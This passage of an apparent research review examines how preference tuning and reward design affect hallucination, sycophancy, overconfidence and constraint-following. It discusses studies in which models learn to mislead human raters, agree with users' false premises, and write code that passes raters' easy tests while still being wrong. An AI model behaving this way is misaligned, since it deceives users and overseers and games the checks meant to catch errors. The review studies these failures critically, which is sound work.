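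Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that passages were cut so short in training that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of examples. The reward model was given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct. In their own runs, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

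The study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the passage from the reward model was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper doesn't mention the choice.

They then repeated the version with general chat preferences, giving both the model and the reward model the full passage. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full passage. Because the model and the reward model both got the full passage at once,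 it is unclear which needed it more. They also did not repeat the human ratings, so raters might still have found the better-trained model's remaining errors convincing.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. They are more useful for showing what happens when the reward can't depend on the source. One of their checks fits this reading. When they rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

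### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user, a bias researchers call sycophancy. This bias matters for hallucination because a model that accepts a false premise has to state something false, as InstructGPT did when it invented experts on eating socks.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias toward answers that match the user's views in 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used those descriptions to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers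 also had an advantage.

The researchers also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that also explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the answer that agreed with the user 45% of the time. The two corrections were equally true, so much of the difference must come from how full and helpful the answer looked. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably on harder topics.

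This was a severe test because each agreeable answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The 95% therefore doesn't measure how often the reward model would favour a falsehood in ordinary training.

Two newer papers suggest that preferences play a smaller role in sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were slightly more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models. Most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT, and preference tuning often changed it little or not at all. For each model, the four most sycophantic training datasets were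 SFT data. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, although some forms of sycophancy increased during it.

A bias in the raters does not necessarily produce an equal bias in the model. The model may already have learned the behaviour in earlier training stages, or other features of the preferred answers may counteract the bias.

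### Confidence and length in reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated a bias towards confidence in reward models. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, added a request for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and appended a random score to each answer. When the reward models compared two copies of the same answer, they consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. Training on such a reward teaches a model to claim confidence whether or not it is right.

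After preference tuning, models claimed high confidence more often than their SFT versions, but the effect on calibration is less clear. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse. With Llama 3, however, calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was lower after PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. On one set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 44 to 26 points while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. This would be expected if the model claimed near-certainty both times and was right more often after PPO. For Mistral, the other model they trained, the error usually rose slightly when the model answered without written reasoning.

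The experiment used an explicit line such as "Confidence: 9", which few users ask for. It doesn't show whether reward models respond as strongly to an assertive tone, though the human raters in the 2023 study did respond to one.

Raters and reward models also reward length. Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until they became repetitive. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality. This bias can increase hallucination, because a longer summary has more room for unsupported details, and it can lead models to exceed a word limit set by the user.

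### Judges that check one requirement at a time

Since 2025, researchers have built tests for the models that judge whether answers meet constraints. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns FollowBench into pairs of answers in which only one meets every constraint. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed just by recognising a stronger model's writing. It has to work out which checks the prompt requires and then carry them out.

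*IF-RewardBench* (2026) tests judges both on overall comparisons and on a checklist, where an answer's score is the share of constraints it meets. The library secretary's request has two constraints, so a correct judge would give 0.5 to both the accurate summary with four bullets and the three-bullet summary that names Helen Marsh. If a developer used this score as a reward, it would discourage invented content only when that content breaks a stated constraint, unless the developer added a checklist item on faithfulness.

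*MCJudgeBench* (2026) allows a third verdict, "partial", for constraints that an answer only partly meets. It also includes altered versions of each answer that should not change the verdicts. If a judge changes its verdict on the number of bullets after a harmless rewording, it was responding to something other than the constraint.

Judges of faithfulness have a harder job because they must compare every claim with the source. In the FACTS Grounding tests, general models acting as judges wrongly accepted between a third and over half of the ungrounded answers. Specialised detectors may be cheaper to run. *FaithLens* (2025) notes that MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter detector, performed about as well as GPT-4o. But judges of constraints and judges of faithfulness are tested on different answers with different scoring rules, so their accuracy figures don't directly show which fault a reward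 would penalise more.

### Is a broken limit easier to punish than an invention?

A simple calculation shows why noticing matters so much. Suppose a judge marks down a faulty answer with probability $d$ and wrongly marks down a sound one with probability $f$, and each mark-down costs $c$ points of reward. On average, the fault then costs

$$c\,(d - f)$$

If raters notice 95% of wrong bullet counts and wrongly object to 3% of correct ones, a wrong count lowers the expected rating by $0.92c$ relative to a correct one. If they notice a third of unsupported details and never object to supported ones, an unsupported detail lowers the expected rating by only $0.33c$. A bonus of $0.5c$ for a fuller or more confident answer would outweigh the second penalty but not the first.

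The one-third figure is the highest the 2023 rater study allows for misreported source text in ordinary answers. The 95% figure is invented because that study can't supply a matching one. The researchers found no format or length errors in ordinary answers, so raters had none to miss. Raters still reported such errors in 3.2% of answers, so they were not perfect judges of format either. Many of the prompts asked only for a summary or a how-to guide and stated no limit.

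There is thus strong evidence that raters miss misreported facts, but only weak evidence that they reliably catch broken constraints. Some constraints also seem harder to check than others. Anyone can see whether a summary has three bullets, but few people will count 400 words unless the screen shows a total. Checking that a summary names only people in the note requires comparing it with the source, just as checking faithfulness does. But an invented name is easy to spot if the source is two sentences long. The amount of work a check takes probably matters most, and for faithfulness that work grows with the length of both the source and the answer.

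The programming task suggests that when only part of a task is easy to check, a model may learn to pass the easy checks while its work is still wrong. Students in a trial wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some of its incorrect programs passed every test the raters wrote. The programs were also harder to read, so raters depended more on those tests. Here too, training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

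### Helping raters and judges to notice more

Raters need to see the source, but that isn't enough. Raters in both human studies had it. In the passage task, the source was about 5,000 tokens long, which takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, and raters had three minutes. They were experienced readers and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, yet they were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so giving raters more time may be at least part of the remedy.

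Expertise probably also helps raters catch errors, since the researchers in the 2023 study found three to five times as many errors in ordinary answers as the crowd workers did. But the researchers also worked more carefully and knew what they were looking for, so the comparison doesn't separate knowledge from effort.

When raters checked an answer against a list of errors before scoring it, their overall scores tracked nearly every type of error more closely than did the scores of raters without the list. But the raters with the list also missed most of the factual errors. The list seems to make people give more weight to the errors they notice, without making them notice many more.

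Marking individual claims should reduce the work of checking. *FaithLens* is a detector that predicts whether a claim is hallucinated and explains why, so that a user can find the error. A rater who sees "Helen Marsh" flagged can look up one name instead of verifying the whole summary. Even if the detector is accurate, raters might not choose differently, and they might trust it too much where it flags nothing.

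For reward models, researchers have measured the effect of several changes on the answers that win:

| Change to the reward | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge of truth picks the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions | about 75% agree with the user's mistake | about 25% |
| The reward model learns to prefer low stated confidence on worse answers (Llama 3, commonsense questions) | calibration error of 22.2 points | 12.1 points |
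| The reward for a medical answer also depends on whether the evidence supports it | 31.8% of justifications fabricated | 4.7% |

The first row shows how much room there was for improvement, because no real judge is perfect. Sharma and colleagues also tried a practical version, adding a request for truthful answers before the conversation that the reward model scored. This reduced sycophancy more than the unchanged reward model did, but much less than the perfect judge did.

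In the second row, Leng and colleagues changed only the reward model, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both versions trained on some prompts that asked for a confidence score. Ordinary PPO without those prompts had an error of 17.3 points, so the gain over it is smaller than the gain in that row. Their method needs no new labels because it assumes the preferred answer in each pair deserves high confidence. Where raters preferred a convincing falsehood, the method would teach the reward model to favour certainty about it.

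The third row comes from *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which trained a medical model that looks up evidence before it answers. When only the final answer earned a reward, the share of fabricated justifications rose from 16.5% to 31.8% during training. Making the reward depend on an automatic check of the evidence cut that share to 4.7% with no loss of accuracy. This shows that rewards can sharply reduce fabrication when they depend on a check for it. It doesn't measure how much harm raters do, because the original reward was for correct answers rather than human preferences. The check is an entailment model that may miss misleading emphasis or a missing caveat. If the same check was used to measure the 4.7%, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to pass the check rather than to fabricate less.

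Developers can also correct the comparisons afterwards without changing the raters. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in pairs where the less factual answer had been preferred.

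## Training experiments on hallucination

The InstructGPT study did not report a hallucination rate for the model that its preference tuning started from. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), made that kind of comparison on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts. It found that preference tuning made summaries more faithful than those of the SFT model it started from. In later experiments on recalled facts, however, tuning on ordinary preferences tended to add false statements. Tuning on preferences chosen for factual accuracy tended to remove them, partly because the models gave less detail.

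### Human preferences and short summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Their dataset contained about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a 24- to 48-token summary by the post's author. They fine-tuned the models on these summaries, collected human comparisons, trained a reward model and ran PPO. PPO started from the fine-tuned models, which were also the baseline in the final ratings, so this comparison isolates the effect of the preference stage much better than OpenAI's later one.

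Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on four qualities. One was accuracy, which here means faithfulness, the extent to which the summary's statements appear in the post. The PPO models scored higher than the SFT models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage of the post's important points. The paper shows the averages only in a chart, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. The larger PPO model received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its SFT counterpart.

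The PPO summaries were also longer. Length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over SFT in overall preference. It probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because a longer summary gives the model more chances to make an error.

Several features of the study favoured faithfulness. The researchers defined a good summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can't read the post, whereas InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness first when they produced training data. The posts were short enough for labellers to check summaries against them. The researchers trained the labellers closely, and the labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

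The SFT model had learned from flawed examples. People who summarise their own posts know things the posts leave out, and they exaggerate. One author wrote that he was "a bit scared" about a first date, but his summary said he was "terrified". Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem in news summaries. They examined 20 cases where labellers strongly preferred an article's first three sentences to its published highlights, and in 10 of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. Preference tuning may therefore have helped partly by correcting what the model had learned from bad examples. Training on carefully written summaries might have had the same effect, but the researchers could not afford enough of them to test this.

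Even these labellers sometimes chose coverage over accuracy. In one post, a woman worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother, and she is having trouble organising her bridesmaids. One summary covered both topics but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other mentioned only the crying and was entirely accurate. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the conflict, so it doesn't show how common such choices were.

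The larger reward model was good at detecting one kind of unfaithfulness, preferring the original summary about 97% of the time when the researchers swapped the roles of the people in it. It was worse at recognising improvements that shortened a summary, preferring the improved version in roughly two thirds of cases, compared with three quarters for people. In a separate test with an earlier reward model, light tuning improved the summaries, but heavy tuning made them worse, and the reward model's scores eventually ran opposite to people's preferences.

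### A faithfulness check as the reward

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model instead of human preferences to compute the reward. The reward was that model's log-probability that the article supports the summary. As in RLHF, a penalty kept the summarization model close to its SFT starting point.

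They used BBC news articles from the XSum dataset, which uses each article's opening sentence as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain details that the rest doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Three raters judged each model's summaries of 100 articles. The lengths below are averages over the whole test set.

| Training of the 11-billion-parameter model | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise | Length in tokens |
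|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| SFT without the unsupported examples | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| SFT, then entailment reward, stronger penalty | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| SFT, then entailment reward, weaker penalty | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The experiment in the second row used the same entailment model to discard 40% of the training examples. This filtering gained 4 points, within the margin of error, while using the checker as a reward gained up to 29. A developer with a decent checker therefore seems to get more from scoring the model's own outputs than from filtering the training examples.

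The best model's summaries were 18% shorter than the SFT model's. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries from the stronger-penalty model for which the checker's verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as a place or a time. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, such as "landed in Florida" with "returned to Earth". In 16, it made a different claim. Much of the gain therefore came from omitting details or making them less specific.

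Raters didn't mind, and found the new summaries more salient. But these were one-sentence summaries of news, where a missing detail matters little. If the library secretary's summary left out Rosa Diaz's deadline for requesting the money, it would be just as faithful but much less useful. The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, took the omission of detail to an extreme and raised its reward by writing summaries half as long as the reference ones.

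The checker was also far more lenient than human raters. It passed 94.7% of the best model's summaries, but raters found only 56.6% fully supported. By majority vote, 39 of the 100 summaries were not fully supported, and 28 of those had a small addition, typically a name (like Helen Marsh), number, place or job title. Most of these had passed the check.

Roit and colleagues also ran their checker on the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had published. It passed 94.6% of the preference-tuned summaries, 94.1% of those from Roit and colleagues' own SFT model and 99.4% of those from the model trained on the entailment reward. The preference-tuned summaries were about a third longer than the SFT ones. The two sets of summaries came from different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. But it suggests that human preferences can make summaries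 longer without making them less faithful, and that rewarding entailment directly reduces unsupported content further, at least by the measure the model was trained on.

### Choosing the supplied text over memory

A model may also ignore the supplied text and answer from memory. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO could correct this. They wrote passages with altered facts and made two answers for each question, a faithful one that follows the passage and a "stubborn" one that follows reality. In one of the harder examples, the passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and name Željko Komšić as the US president. The question is who heads the state of which Moore is a citizen. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the stubborn answer is Charles III.

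They started from finished instruction-tuned models. The table gives the share of answers that followed the passage when it contained one altered fact.

| Model | Before training | SFT on the faithful answers | DPO on faithful and stubborn answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% |

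With Llama 2, DPO raised the share of replies that exactly matched the expected answer from 0.5% to 64.7%, while it was 0.4% after SFT. Both methods used the same faithful answers, so DPO's rejected answers appear to account for nearly all the difference. However, the SFT run may have been too weak to be a fair baseline, since effective fine-tuning should at least have changed the form of the replies. A different prompt, without any training, raised Llama 2's score to 77.3% and Qwen2's to 58.0%, but slightly lowered Llama 3's.

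The experiment measures whether a model favors the text over its memory. A model could do well on it and still add an invented name to an otherwise accurate summary. Bi and colleagues found no drop in TruthfulQA scores after training, but those scores are weak evidence of how complete or useful a model's answers from a document are.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) noticed that answers that copied more from the source contained fewer hallucinations, so in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* they used preference training to increase copying. However, a summary assembled from the note's own sentences could be perfectly faithful and still barely summarise it. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) addresses unreliable checkers by building its DPO pairs from several automatic measures, treating none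 of them as perfect.

### Withholding credit for good writing

A reward for faithfulness alone favours short, cautious answers, and adding a second reward for good writing lets style compensate for an invention. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, tried to avoid both problems with a conditional reward. Their reward model marks the unsupported parts of an answer and also compares its writing with that of a reference answer. If $s$ is the share of the answer's text that it marks and $w$ is the score for writing, the total reward is

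$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + w & \text{if } s = 0 \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \end{cases}$$

A summary scores −0.1 if the reward model marks a tenth of its text as invented. A fuller or more confident style can't offset that penalty.

On Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, this training reduced the rate of hallucinated answers to questions about supplied documents from 3.29% to 1.02%. For summaries, the rate fell by more than 85%. The model's score on a creative-writing test rose from 16.95% to 27.54%, so the training had not made its responses overcautious in general. However, the conditional rule was not clearly better than adding the two rewards together. It produced fewer hallucinated summaries, but slightly more hallucinated answers to questions and a lower creative-writing score.

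The reported hallucination rates are probably too low, because the reward model used to train the system also judged it. Among summaries labelled by people, this reward model detected only 61% of those with hallucinations, and among answers to questions it detected 65%. Training against it favours the kinds of hallucination it misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, and a good score for stories doesn't show whether the summaries kept their detail.

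### Recalled facts: preferring answers the model could not have written

When a prompt includes no source text, a preferred answer can be entirely true and still teach a model to make up facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, showed this first with short biographies. They trained Llama 2 7B on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 people, measuring accuracy with FActScore, the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia supports. The training biographies came from either the base model alone or the same model with a search system that retrieved relevant text. Retrieval made the biographies much more accurate.

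| Model | FActScore | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on the base model's own answers | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on answers written with retrieval | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own answers, more factual over less factual | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, answers written with retrieval over its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

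In the last row, every preferred answer came from the more accurate system, yet the tuned model produced about 60% more false facts than the base model. When the preferred and rejected answers both came from the model itself and differed in accuracy, false facts became slightly less common.

Lin and colleagues explain this by the knowledge mismatch described earlier, since the retrieved answers contained facts the model didn't know. The SFT results are consistent with this, but they differ by only 2.2 points. The DPO difference is much larger, and it has another possible explanation. Answers written with retrieval differ from the model's own in style as well as content, and DPO rewards any difference that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. The model may have learned to write as specifically as someone who has just looked everything up. The result for a user is the same either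 way, but separating the two explanations would require preferred answers in the retrieved style that contain only facts the model already knows.

This pilot had a single task, and only accuracy mattered. Lin and colleagues then moved to general instructions and the larger Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and applied DPO, using the fine-tuned model to judge which answers were more helpful. For instructions that called for facts, they also built a second set of preferences by checking answers against retrieved text and preferring the more factual one.

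The table gives the average numbers of correct and false facts per answer on three sets of requests. The last column shows how often, on 805 general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained with ordinary DPO.

| Training | Biographies (correct / false) | Alpaca factual requests (correct / false) | FAVA requests (correct / false) | Preferred to ordinary DPO |
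|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 21.1 / 26.8 | 16.7 / 29.0 | 21.2 / 25.8 | 27.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 / 35.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 50% (itself) |
| SFT, then DPO for factuality only | 19.8 / 23.9 | 17.5 / 19.0 | 20.0 / 15.9 | 40.8% |
| SFT, then DPO for both | 23.7 / 30.3 | 23.1 / 28.7 | 27.1 / 23.3 | 51.7% |

Ordinary DPO increased the number of false facts on all three sets. It also made answers 22% longer for biographies and over 60% longer on the other two sets, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the model became less reliable. The model did become less reliable on biographies, where about 70% of the extra facts were false and the FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. On the Alpaca requests, the score rose from 38.6 to 41.6 because slightly more than half of the extra facts were true. On the FAVA requests, the score, which averages the percentage of correct facts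 in each answer, fell from 54.4 to 52.9, but the share of correct facts pooled over all answers rose from 45% to 51%.

*FLAME* supports a narrower conclusion than its claim that standard alignment often leads to more hallucination might suggest. Answers contain more false statements after ordinary DPO, but whether a given statement is more likely to be false depends on the request. Individual statements in biographies were more likely to be false, perhaps because many of the people were obscure and the model had run out of facts it had learned about them.

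SFT worsened results on that task more than DPO did. With five sample biographies in its prompt, the base model scored 53.1 and produced 13.5 false facts per biography. SFT on human answers lowered the score by 8.4 points and added 13.3 false facts per biography. Ordinary DPO then lowered the score by another 2.4 points and added another 8.2 false facts per biography.

Lin and colleagues avoided much of the increase in false facts from SFT by training on the base model's own answers to factual instructions and human answers to the rest. The resulting model produced 19.5 false facts per biography and followed instructions about as well as the model trained only on human answers.

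DPO for factuality alone reduced false facts in every test without making answers shorter overall. On the Alpaca and FAVA requests, its answers were about a fifth longer than the SFT model's but contained 20% to 24% fewer checkable facts, so by that measure they were vaguer. They still did better than the SFT model's answers on general instructions, though not as well as those from ordinary DPO. Lin and colleagues note that this version resembles an earlier method by Tian and colleagues, who also used DPO on pairs ranked by factuality.

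Training on both kinds of preference removed some of the false facts that ordinary DPO had added, with little loss of helpfulness. With the improved SFT stage as well, the model scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for ordinary training. It still produced 28.5 false facts per biography, slightly more than the plain SFT model, because it wrote more. When asked about an obscure actress, a model trained with factual preferences gave a relatively short answer, while the ordinary DPO model gave a detailed one with many errors. This vagueness seems appropriate because it appears where the model lacks knowledge.

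### Correcting the preference data

Chaduvula and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Besides swapping pairs in which the less factual answer had won, their method, F-DPO, gives extra weight to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer. If $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the loss for such a pair becomes

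$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda)\big)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses its influence once the model clearly favours the right answer. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, a pair with $m = 50$ has a weight of 0.007 in the next training step. Subtracting $\lambda$ raises that weight to 0.993, so the model keeps learning from the pair for much longer.

The baselines were the finished instruction-tuned models and the same models after ordinary DPO. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and answers that scored below 5 counted as hallucinations.

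| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate on five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but on Gemma 2 2B it was still worse than no further training. The models had already been through their developers' post-training, so these results show the effect of another round of preference tuning, not the effect of the first round on an SFT model.

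The most striking result, Qwen3-8B's fall from 42.4% to 8.4%, needs particular caution. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 general instructions, the same model hallucinated in about 14 answers (1.7%) before training and 24 (3.0%) after F-DPO. Its starting rate of 42.4% is also oddly high, more than twice that of the older Qwen2-7B. On the first test set, the judge found nearly half of Qwen3-8B's original answers inadequate, compared with 4% on AlpacaEval. Problems other than false facts, such as incomplete answers, may have lowered its scores on the first set.

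GPT-4o-mini also labelled the training data, so F-DPO trained the models on judgments from the same model that later graded them. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, which is good, but it could still make the same errors in both labelling and grading. The labelling prompt also defined hallucination broadly, counting answers that were vague, incomplete or missing critical facts as well as those that were false.

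Refusals also make the result harder to interpret. In one published example, a user asks for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The judge gave the compliant answer 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal actions, and gave F-DPO's refusal a 9. If the test set contains many such requests, some of the measured drop in hallucination comes from an increase in refusals. Chaduvula and colleagues treat the better refusals as a benefit, and they may be one for safety, but they aren't evidence that a model states fewer falsehoods.

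The same judge's helpfulness scores rose for all seven models on the first test set and hardly changed on AlpacaEval, with a small drop for Qwen3-8B from 8.21 to 8.00. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, where a model can't gain by refusing, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO but fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. As in *FLAME*, SFT lowered accuracy more than ordinary DPO did, in this case to 37.1%.

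### Rewarding only the right answer

Rewarding answers that match a known correct answer, rather than answers raters prefer, removes the influence of raters' taste in style but leaves everything before the final answer unchecked. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studies small models that reason in writing before answering questions about supplied documents. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer made unfaithful reasoning more common among responses with correct answers, which an accuracy score would not reveal. Rewarding individual steps as well improved faithfulness, though a language model did part of the judging.

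A model can also answer correctly but state the wrong level of confidence. Yu and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues, who found that conventional reinforcement learning worsened calibration on unfamiliar tests and proposed rewarding correctness and calibration together. One simple reward of this kind gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong answer then scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%.

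If a model is right with probability $q$ and states exactly that confidence, its expected reward is

$$q - q(1-q) = q^2$$

This is above zero whenever $q$ is, so if declining scores 0, the model still does better by guessing, and it does best by admitting that it is guessing. The developer has to give some credit for declining to make it worthwhile. With 0.25 points for "I don't know", for instance, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident. Too much credit would again produce a model that declines everything.

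### Results by training stage

| Study | Stage changed | Kind of task | Effect on invention | Effect on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | PPO on human preferences, after SFT | Summaries of posts | Higher accuracy ratings | Top marks rose from 20% to 45%; longer summaries |
| Roit and colleagues | Entailment reward, after SFT | One-sentence news summaries | Fully supported summaries rose from 27.3% to 56.6% | More salient; 18% shorter, with details dropped |
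| Bi and colleagues | DPO on faithful and stubborn answers | Questions about altered passages | Llama 3 followed the passage in 69.7% of answers, up from 35.8% | No loss on TruthfulQA |
| Yu and colleagues | Conditional reward for writing | Questions about documents | Fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, by its own reward model | Better creative writing |
| Lin and colleagues | Ordinary DPO, after SFT | Biographies | False facts rose from 26.8 to 35.0 | Preferred to SFT in 72.9% of general comparisons; longer answers |
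| Lin and colleagues | DPO for factuality only, after SFT | Biographies | False facts fell from 26.8 to 23.9 | Preferred to ordinary DPO in 40.8% of general comparisons |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | Ordinary DPO on finished models | General requests | Rose on five of seven models | Rose on all seven on the main test set |
| Chaduvula and colleagues | F-DPO on finished models | General requests | Fell on six of seven models | Rose on the main test set; little change on AlpacaEval |

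## Training experiments on explicit constraints

The InstructGPT study left open whether preference tuning improves constraint-following beyond what a model learns from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The Allen Institute for AI has since released its training data and the models from each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. In its recipes, SFT seems to account for most of a model's score on constraints that a program can check. Preference tuning raises the score moderately when many of the preference pairs are about constraints. Training with rewards from a program that checks the constraints can raise it further, but sometimes makes the rest of the answer worse.

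### Scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at three sizes, first with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They measured constraint-following with IFEval's per-prompt score. They also wrote a second test with 52 constraints not in IFEval, and did not look at its results while developing the models.

| Test | Parameters | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
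|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 8 billion | 72.8% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| IFEval | 70 billion | 82.1% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| IFEval | 405 billion | 82.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| Unfamiliar constraints | 8 billion | 17.6% | 23.9% | 24.3% |
| Unfamiliar constraints | 70 billion | 26.8% | 26.4% | 27.8% |

The effect of SFT depends heavily on the examples. Base models of the same generation scored 42.3% (8 billion parameters) and 57.7% (70 billion) on IFEval after SFT on the previous Tülu dataset, and the new examples raised these scores by 30 and 24 points. Much of that gain came from synthetic examples that targeted mathematics, coding and precise instructions. Removing them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6% but left its score on unfamiliar constraints at about 18%, so they had taught the model the kinds of constraint in IFEval and very little about others.

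DPO added 8.3 points at the smallest size but only 0.5 at 70 billion parameters. The larger model started from a higher score, and its preference data lacked a set of about 20,000 pairs written to teach constraints. The 8.3-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary preferences, because about 35% of the pairs used at that size came from datasets aimed at constraints. DPO made a bigger difference to general chat. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted share of answers that a judge preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 12.4% to 33.5%.

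The RLVR gains are too small to support strong conclusions. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a gain of 1.3 points is seven prompts. Lambert and colleagues also chose which version of the smallest model to keep partly by its IFEval score. The RLVR stage for the 405-billion-parameter model used only mathematics problems, so that model's extra point can't come from rewarding it for following constraints. Some runs of the smallest model reached 84.8%, but these tended to do worse on other tests.

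The institute's later models score much higher. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the flagship Olmo 3.1 Think 32B reaches 93.8% on IFEval and 68.1% on IFBench, which tests 58 less familiar constraints. The previous generation's model of the same size, OLMo 2 Instruct, scored 85.8% and 36.4%. The new model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and the researchers report gains at each stage. But they also changed the base model and all the training data, and taught the new model to reason in writing before it answers, so the 32-point rise on IFBench can't be attributed to any single stage. The last part of the base model's training also included instruction data, which makes the distinction between base model and assistant less clear.

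### From a checker to pairs and rewards

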